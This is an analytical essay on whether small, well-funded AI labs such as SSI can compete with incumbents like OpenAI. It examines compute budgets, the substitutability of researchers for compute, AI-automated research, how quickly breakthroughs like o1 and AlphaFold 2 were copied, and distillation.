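SSI had raised $3 billion by late 2025. Larger companies raise much more, but Sutskever told Patel that he thinks the difference in research compute is much smaller than people assume. Larger companies spend a lot of their money on inference, which means running finished models for users. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and some of their researchers have to work on product features. They then divide the remaining compute among many projects and kinds of model, while SSI can put nearly everything into its research.

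### Testing the budget argument

Sutskever is right that serving users takes a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D (research and model training). But the R&D half was several times what SSI could afford. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

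Little of this was spent on the final training runs of released models. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024, those runs cost about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. If the proportions were the same in 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on such work, more than the $5 to 6 billion that Patel cited.

Epoch AI worked out the cost of the final training runs and subtracted it from the total spent on R&D compute. The remainder includes both trial runs for the next product and tests of unusual ideas. Sutskever's argument depends on how much goes to the unusual ideas, which OpenAI has not published.

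If SSI spent its $3 billion entirely on compute over three years, it would have $1 billion a year. If OpenAI divided $8 billion equally among eight projects, each would also get $1 billion, and with dozens of projects each would get much less. The argument works on this point, but OpenAI could give a promising idea $1 billion at any time by cutting its other experiments by an eighth. An incumbent can shift its spending this way once it knows which idea to back.

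Sutskever also treats serving users purely as a cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a model with the opposite effect, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which improve the next generation. For now, investors cover much of the bill. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025, reported by The Information and cited by Epoch AI, was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation on revenue of $4.5 billion. But investors probably fund a company with paying customers more readily than one without a product.

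#### The figures for 2026

OpenAI and SSI have both grown since the interview. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of it goes to R&D again, that would be $25 billion. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* puts SSI's total funding at about $8 billion, including $5 billion that Nvidia invested in July. OpenAI's R&D compute for a single year would therefore be about three times everything SSI has raised, as it was in 2025.

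The Nvidia deal also gives SSI priority access to a new generation of chips, which the two companies say will raise its compute tenfold. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would grow tenfold in about 20 months, so SSI would narrow the gap only if its new chips arrive sooner.

For testing an idea, how much compute a lab has matters more than how that amount compares with a larger lab's. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 H100 chips for a year, enough for about 70 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size Ord gives for frontier pre-training. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The half used for R&D was about 15 times as large as those 57,000 chips, enough for about 1,000 such runs a year, but a lab doesn't need that many to find out whether one method works.

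The budget argument is therefore fairly strong for a well-funded lab that wants to validate a few ideas, but weak for one that wants to train the best model by known methods. Sutskever accepts this weakness, and told Patel that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm. The argument also applies much better to SSI than to a lab with $1 billion in total, which could afford only one such year and would have nothing left for salaries.

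A lab with enough money can rent the chips it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Small labs hope good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

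Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 0, the company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, because each researcher needs a fixed amount. If σ is 1, it doubles its compute per researcher. If σ is 2.58, it uses about six times as much compute per researcher, because compute can replace much of the researchers' work.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in this formula:

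F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). In the table, both inputs have equal weight and the lab starts with one unit of each.

| σ | Research effort with ten times the researchers and the same compute | Researchers a lab needs to make up for having a tenth of the compute |
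|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 times as many |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 2.5 times as many |

When σ is 0.5, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can never exceed a fifth of its rival's research effort, however many people it hires. When σ is 2.58, it could catch up by hiring two and a half times as many people, or perhaps much better ones.

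#### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, so its response to changing prices would reveal σ.

Measuring compute directly gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per researcher that the two inputs look easy to substitute for each other.

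They then measured research compute by how many frontier-sized experiments it could run. This alternative is reasonable because testing whether a method works in large models requires larger experiments as those models grow. The estimate became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers can't do without such experiments.

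The data are too poor to choose between the estimates. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute, nine times as much was used outside the final training runs as in them. The two sources probably define research and training differently, but the contrast shows how uncertain this input is. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. In the 2026 paper they co-wrote with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call their findings on this question inconclusive.

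For a small lab, σ probably depends on the idea being tested. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size predict results at full size, a lab can run a thousand times as many of them with the same chips. A lab that designs such tests better than its rivals could therefore make up for a good deal of missing compute. But if a method's advantage appears only in large runs, no number of researchers could make up for the compute the lab lacks.

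The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that such a model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a few people have ideas that no number of others would have, a lab's headcount is a poor guide to what it can discover.

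### The organisational case for small labs

A small lab may also use its people better. Sutskever describes market competition as a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs, and he likes the idea of a lab that ignores it and releases something only when it is ready. A researcher at such a lab can spend a year on a method that makes the current model worse, while the same researcher at a company with a release due in three months would compete for chips with people who can improve the next version.

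Unusual ideas may also get a better hearing at small labs. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Jerry Tworek, who later founded Core Automation, said he left OpenAI in January 2026 to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. This suggests that at least one senior researcher found OpenAI too restrictive, although people who leave an employer to do something new are likely to say it would have been harder to do there.

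A small lab also has less to lose when a training run fails, whereas a failure in one of a large company's biggest runs can waste more than $1 billion. But the large company can afford far more failed small runs than a small lab can. Caution about its flagship model need not stop it from testing strange ideas in small runs, and may only delay adding the successful ones to the flagship.

Sutskever also sees a drawback to staying out of the market, because he thinks people understand powerful AI only when they can see it at work. He said this might lead SSI to release something earlier than planned. Patel added that engineers made aeroplanes and Linux safer mostly by deploying them and correcting the failures. A lab without users learns about its mistakes more slowly.

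#### Talent and the record of inventions

Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute will innovate faster, partly because the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers. These labs can pay enormous sums to hire leading researchers away from other labs, and they seem to pay junior researchers more too. An early-career research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The OpenAI and Anthropic salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

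The comparison was meant for Chinese labs and developers of open models, and it fits American neolabs less well. A lab that has raised billions can match a $350,000 salary and offer shares that would be worth a lot if it succeeded. Several of these labs also exist because famous researchers left an incumbent. But a famous founder doesn't guarantee many experienced colleagues. FutureSearch could identify only two of the roughly 50 people at SSI as former senior staff of the three leading developers.

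Epoch AI also points to the record of inventions at Google and OpenAI, which shows that a large company can support original research. The record is weaker evidence that a small lab can't, because hardly any small labs had a billion dollars for research before 2024. The transformer paper had eight authors, a smaller group than most neolabs, but they also had Google's chips for further tests and colleagues who could build on the result.

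### AI systems that do research

AI systems now do part of the research at the largest developers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic rated the tasks with its own models and has published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

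A 26% share need not speed up research much. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The true speedup could still be larger than 1.35 times, since Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

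OpenAI, which also measured its own progress, said in the same month in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The term means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

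These systems are much better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but that models rarely solve complex debugging problems. In one comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Other researchers had language models attempt whole research projects and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

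#### Whether progress has begun to feed itself

If better AI speeds up research enough, progress could accelerate even without more people or chips. Cunningham's team calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and works out how strong the effect would have to be.

They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and reason in three steps:

1. A new model that scores one point higher raises research effort by some percentage, x.
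2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so x% more effort should eventually make algorithms about x% more efficient.
3. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

One point of progress therefore leads to another 0.065 × x points. Each round of progress is larger than the last only if 0.065 × x exceeds 1, so x must be more than about 15.

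The team has almost no direct evidence about x, the percentage by which each extra point of AI capability speeds up research, but a rough calculation puts it at 9 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point gained would lead to about 0.6 of a further point, so the effect would fade. x is probably lower than 9, because the team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high and because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

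But 9% is an average, and the authors believe the effect is growing. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the gain over those five would be nearly 15% a point, close to the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months, which is one sign of growing use.

Released models show no clear sign that progress has accelerated. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score on the index rose at close to the pace it has kept since 2024. AI-led work from the summer of 2026 may not have reached released models yet, so these scores are better evidence about 2025 than about the present.

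Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks whether past trends could lead to a later acceleration and finds it about as likely as not in his model. For that to happen, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the tasks only people can do don't hold back overall progress. AI must also do more work per chip quickly enough to make up for a fixed number of chips having to cover more and more tasks.

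He expresses each condition as a return on research, which must be greater than 1. The return for taking over tasks is 3.45. He bases it on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The return for work per chip is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

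Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration. His model leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new models. If σ for researchers and experiments is near zero, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, a shortage of experiments could stop an acceleration even if both of his conditions hold.

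### Whom automated research favours

Incumbents can use their best models before anyone else and run more copies of them. In its article on compute-poor labs, Epoch AI says this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years.

Automation matters for competition because it makes the number of researchers a lab has depend on its compute. At present, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can still have equally good people. With σ at 1 and equal weights, its research effort would be about a third of its rival's. If AI did all the research, the same lab would also have a tenth of the researchers, so its research effort would fall to a tenth of its rival's.

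A lab with many chips and very few people could instead gain from automation. Suppose it has a tenth of its rival's compute but only a twentieth of its researchers, all equally good. Its research effort is now about a fourteenth of its rival's, and full automation would raise it to a tenth. SSI, with about 50 staff and billions of dollars, may be in this position if its researchers are only as good as those elsewhere. But SSI's chances depend on its researchers being much better, and if they are, automation would remove its main advantage.

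A lab with a tenth of a larger lab's research effort may make more than a tenth of its progress. Ten times as many AI researchers would often try the same things, and economists usually assume that such duplication reduces the return on extra effort. If progress rises with the square root of effort, the smaller lab makes about a third as much progress as the larger one.

### Whether backing a small lab is a bet against self-improving AI

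FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped produce the timelines behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the incumbents' advantages make investing in neolabs inconsistent with believing in self-improving AI. If AI starts rapidly improving itself soon, FutureSearch expects the incumbents to be far ahead before any neolab has a competitive model. Its median forecasts for when neolabs will have one fall between 2031 and 2039. On this view, the investment makes sense only if language models stop improving or AI takes more than ten years to become massively disruptive.

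Sutskever's views partly fit this description. He told Patel that everyone has been locked into one big idea, self-improving AI, and that he thinks there is something better to build. He also expects present methods to "go some distance and then peter out". But Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean founded in August 2026, is on FutureSearch's list and doesn't fit the description. It aims to automate research, and FutureSearch expects it to do so mainly with other companies' models.

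#### Renting the incumbents' models

One reply to FutureSearch, suggested by Discovery Loop's plan, is that small labs can rent the same models as everyone else, so automated research speeds them up too. That applies to models on sale, but Epoch AI notes that leading developers could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to chosen customers. The faster models improve, the further behind a small lab falls if it gets them a few months late. A lab that rents also pays its competitor for each hour of research, while the competitor pays only to run the chips.

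Access to the same AI tools helps small labs catch up with incumbents only if small labs benefit more from them. If AI makes both sides three times as productive, an incumbent with ten times the research effort still has ten times as much.

#### Trying more original ideas

AI tools might help small labs more than large ones. Sutskever names two bottlenecks in research, having ideas and bringing them to life, and the second takes engineering as well as compute. A lab with 50 people and 50 ideas can't build careful tests of them all. If AI agents write the code, run the tests and check the results, the same lab can try many more ideas. An incumbent with thousands of engineers was probably less short of engineering labour to begin with. The Decoder reports a scenario from Anthropic in which people still set the direction of research and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

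This reply is strongest if people remain better than AI at deciding what to try. Cunningham's team thinks research agents may get very good at improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, while remaining worse at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. The easily checked improvements can also run out. If chip software already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed, automated research can at most double its speed. If people keep that advantage, an investor could expect AI to speed up most research and still back a small group with an unusual idea about learning.

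The same authors describe a risk to the small group. An AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might come across a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning after release. The companies that run the most research agents would then be the most likely to find the method that the small lab was founded to discover.

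## How long a breakthrough stays with the lab that made it

A small lab that finds a much better method first can lead the frontier only if it stays ahead long enough to use the method. Larger companies will try to copy it, and they have more chips to run it on.

### An illustration with round numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a challenger has one unit of compute and an incumbent has ten. The challenger finds a method that is 30 times as compute-efficient as existing ones, which gives it 30 units of effective compute, three times as much as the incumbent. Once the incumbent copies the method, it has 300 units of effective compute, again ten times as much as the challenger.

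To express the threefold lead in time, suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from more chips and threefold from better algorithms. The lead in years is then

ln(g/10)/ln(15)

where g is the gain in efficiency and 10 is the incumbent's advantage in compute. For a gain of 30, this is 1.10/2.71, or 0.41 years, so the lead is worth about five months of ordinary progress. The incumbent's tenfold advantage after copying is worth about ten months. If compute grew only fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the challenger's lead would still be worth about five months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it would be worth a little over three.

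If both labs keep adding chips and making ordinary improvements at the same rate, the lead lasts until the incumbent has trained a model with the copied method. If the challenger keeps up with ordinary improvements but can't add chips, the incumbent gains on it fivefold a year and catches up after about eight months, even without copying. The table shows this second case, which is harder for the challenger.

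| Gain in efficiency | Challenger's effective compute relative to the incumbent's | Ordinary progress this is worth | Lead if nobody copies | Lead if copied after 6 months | Lead if copied after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 30 | 3 | 5 months | 8 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 10 | 10 months | 17 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 months | 34 months | 6 months | 12 months |

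A tenfold gain only lets the challenger catch up with the incumbent. Above about 100-fold, a larger gain increases the challenger's lead but doesn't make it last longer if the incumbent can copy the method within a year.

The incumbent has ten times the lab's compute, so it can catch up using a crude copy that is only three times as efficient as the old methods, while the lab's version is 30 times as efficient. If the method helps more in larger runs, as the transformer did, a full copy would put the incumbent more than ten times ahead.

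#### What would change the result

Secrecy would delay copying, but a lab that keeps everything secret earns nothing from its method. Selling a product made with the method shows competitors that something works. SSI's plan to release little or nothing along the way protects a discovery better than Flapping Airplanes' plan to sell its technology, but it means SSI has to rely on investors for longer.

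A method that needed little compute would make the incumbent's extra chips less useful. If a few thousand chips gave nearly the full benefit, the challenger would stay roughly level with the incumbent after the incumbent copied the method, instead of falling ten times behind. Other labs that copied it would also be roughly level with them.

The challenger could also use its lead to raise money and buy chips, but it would have to grow extremely fast. The incumbent's compute would grow 2.2-fold in six months, so the challenger would need 22 times its original compute to match the incumbent by the time it copied the breakthrough. If the challenger started by spending $5 billion a year on compute, a tenth of OpenAI's commitment for 2026, it would have to reach about $110 billion a year at constant prices. The chips might not be available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate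 that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

A lab might keep a lead in business after losing its lead in ability. *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded, but considers whether an early lead in AI could compound instead, since competitors can catch up in ability without catching up economically. A lab that had won customers and long-term chip contracts would keep some of that benefit after others copied its method.

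### How a method gets out

Publication is the simplest way for a breakthrough to spread beyond the lab that made it. Google described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and anyone could then build one. A small lab can choose not to publish, but it has less control over the other ways ideas spread.

Researchers who change employers can't legally take code or documents, but they remember what worked and what failed, and knowing what failed saves the new employer many experiments. California, where Flapping Airplanes is based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. A lab of a couple of dozen has fewer people who could leak its method than OpenAI does, but each of them probably knows much more of it.

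Knowing that something is possible also helps other labs catch up. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. A company must divide its experiments among many candidate ideas until someone shows that one works, and then it can concentrate on that one.

Researchers can often work out the rest from talks, product announcements and the product's behaviour. Two cases show how quickly this can happen.

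### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale RL to improve the model's chain of thought, but did not explain how to reproduce the training. It also included the two charts of o1's scores that Ord later used. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

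Competitors followed within months:

- *20 November 2024*: DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and the mathematics test MATH. This was ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement.
- *December 2024*: Google had a competing model by 20 December, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI launched its best new AI model in September* (2024), a summary of a Business Insider article.
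- *January 2025*: DeepSeek released the full R1 with its method and parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1. On the newer AIME 2025, R1 was slightly behind, at 75% to 80%.
- *March 2025*: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from o1, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had first shown the method six and a half months earlier.

DeepSeek did not need the hidden reasoning because it scored final answers automatically and used GRPO, which it had developed earlier in 2024. Its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, gave no meaningful improvement on AIME, and RL began to work well only at 32 billion parameters and above. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

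DeepSeek's base model may also have learned something indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use text from those models in the final phase of pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers generated by those models.

#### When the clock started

OpenAI's lead was longer than it looks when counted from the announcement. According to a comment published with *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), the method dates back to about August 2023 inside OpenAI. That would put DeepSeek more than a year behind, with most of the gap coming before OpenAI released anything. Also according to the comment, o1-preview was much weaker than the full o1, which was still in training.

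Copying can also be faster than release dates suggest. A writer at Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. Nobody has confirmed this, but it isn't implausible for a company with a strong model and experience with RL.

Reasoning was an unusually easy breakthrough to copy because competitors could add it to models they already had, as an extra stage of training. A method that replaced the transformer or pre-training would take longer to copy, because an incumbent would have to write new software, repeat years of tuning and train a model from scratch. The kind of discovery LeCun and Byrnes have in mind would therefore protect a small lab better than the kind Hassabis expects, which developers could add to a language model.

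### The near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2

Every two years, research groups compete in a contest called CASP to predict the folded shapes of proteins whose structures are not yet public. At the end of 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than every other entry. DeepMind outlined the system at the CASP conference but did not immediately publish the details.

In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) at the University of Washington list what they knew about AlphaFold 2. It started from sets of related protein sequences and used attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate distant parts of its input. It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances, and a further network refined the positions of the atoms. DeepMind trained the whole system together. The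 Washington team did not know the exact design or how DeepMind had measured error in training.

They tried many ways of combining these ideas. The best design, RoseTTAFold, processed sequences, distances and three-dimensional positions together. According to GeekWire, the team posted its paper in June 2021, and David Baker, the laboratory's leader, acknowledged that the work was based on DeepMind's advances. *Science* published the paper on 15 July, the same day DeepMind's paper appeared and about seven months after the conference.

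UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* says the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, but some of the gap remained. On the contest proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of similarity to the true shape and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to Epoch AI's reading of a chart. Baek's team suggests that limited hardware may be one reason. They had so little memory that they trained the network on pieces of proteins totaling 260 amino acids. DeepMind also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one chip after an initial search.

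An incumbent copying a small lab would have plenty of hardware but an incomplete description of the breakthrough. Under the model above, it could miss most of the efficiency gain and still catch up.

Both cases may make copying look easier than it is, because people write about the successes. Baker's laboratory also had the next-best method in the contest, and DeepSeek had one of the strongest models outside the United States. But an incumbent copying a neolab would be just as well prepared.

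### How long the best models stay ahead

The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times. The median lead after GPT-4's lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

Some of these leads were tiny. Claude Fable 5 took first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. At 15 points a year, that lead amounts to less than a month of progress.

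Companies with similar methods release models at different times and take turns in first place, so a model can lose the top spot after seven weeks even if no competitor copied a discovery in that time. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* gives the example of GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released within a week of Claude Opus 4.6. A week is far too short to train a large model, so Z.ai must have done most of the work before Opus 4.6 came out.

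OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 private, but competitors knew the general approach and still needed a year to assemble the chips, data and experience to match it. A year's lead is probably the best a challenger could hope for without a secret method that others can't reconstruct.

### Copying what a model can do

A competitor can also train on a model's outputs without knowing how its developer built it. This is called distillation, which originally meant training a new model on the probabilities an existing model assigns to every possible next token. Companies usually show customers only the text, so most people now also use the word for training on that text.

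DeepSeek tested this with R1. It collected about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems and the rest general tasks such as writing. It then used them to train existing open models, including several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, without any RL. The last row of the table shows a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained with RL for more than 10,000 steps instead of on these examples. All scores are percentages.

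| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
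| RL without a teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA, which has four answer choices per question. At 32 billion parameters, copying R1 worked much better than RL alone and took far less compute. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $1,150 at the chip price used earlier. That leaves out the cost of making the teacher and the original Qwen model.

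#### Several-fold savings

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models and found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence about broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold,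 but probably not tenfold.

Competitors with ordinary access to a model can collect enough of its output to train their own. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, those would total 100 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. Some developers allow the practice. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1's licence lets anyone train new models on its outputs.

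#### Why it rarely puts a lab ahead

A student model mainly learns what its teacher can already do, so a lab that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to build a better teacher. A student can sometimes slightly outperform its teacher, as in the experiments by Kim's team, and a lab can add its own RL. But DeepSeek concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more RL.

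A neolab with a better learning method would be partly protected from distillation, in which competitors train their own models on another model's answers. If the lab sold a model that could learn a new job in a day, competitors could copy the skills that showed in its answers, but not its ability to learn the next job as quickly. If the lab used its method only to make an ordinary language model more cheaply, competitors could get much of the benefit through distillation without discovering the method.

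### Epoch AI's verdict on a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not compete at the frontier. Faster innovation seemed more likely to favour the richer labs. Copying helps both rich and poor labs, since large companies read poorer labs' papers too. Distillation helps the poorer labs more, but probably not enough to let them compete at the frontier.

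A lab that understood a competitor's new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the competitor would keep improving in the meantime. Chinese labs such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying saves them only part of the research. Economists have found that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. The comparison is loose, but this benefit from others' research is small next to a tenfold difference in compute.

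The record of Chinese labs fits this conclusion. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. At the growth rates in the model above, a seven-month lag equals about a fivefold gap in effective compute. A lab with a tenth of the compute and no other advantage would be about ten months behind, so copying and efficiency may have narrowed the gap in effective compute from tenfold to about fivefold. This calculation is very rough because the labs' compute varies widely and Epoch AI has poor data on their total budgets.

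Epoch AI allows several exceptions. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could make up for the gap, though Epoch AI notes that these are rare. A lab could also compete in a narrow field, where distillation saves much more, or sell a cheaper model that is not the best. And a lab short of compute today might obtain more.

The neolabs are betting mainly on the first of these exceptions. The verdict therefore doesn't rule out their success.

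### OpenAI and Anthropic as earlier challengers

Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to take the lead. Anthropic started as a small offshoot of OpenAI and later took the lead itself. Radical Ventures, an investor in several neolabs, calls the two companies "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier.

The first GPT model was cheap to train, as OpenAI used only eight GPUs for a month in 2018. Two years later, it trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion and built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft had reportedly invested about $3 billion by the end of 2022, shortly before GPT-4 came out.

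Google was slow to respond, although it knew the idea and had the chips. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, but it didn't open a chatbot to the public until 2023. A company can fail to exploit even its own invention for years. A neolab could benefit from the same slowness, particularly if its method threatened an incumbent's successful products. But since ChatGPT's release, every incumbent has seen how much such a delay can help a competitor.

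Anthropic shows how knowledge can spread when staff move between labs. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 with years of experience in scaling language models, and the company took the lead on Epoch AI's index in early 2024 with Claude 3 Opus. Getting there still took three years and a great deal of its partners' money. Claude 3 Opus probably needed about as much compute as GPT-4, and a few months before its release, Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion.

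Neither company got ahead by keeping a new learning method secret. OpenAI published much about its early GPT models, and its advantage came largely from scaling a known design before others were willing to. These precedents show that a young company can reach the frontier with enough compute, but they are much weaker evidence that a secret method could replace that compute.

#### Whether the route is still open

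Competing with the largest AI labs costs far more than it did before ChatGPT. According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. SSI alone has raised about $8 billion, but that would pay for only about two months of the compute OpenAI has committed to for 2026.

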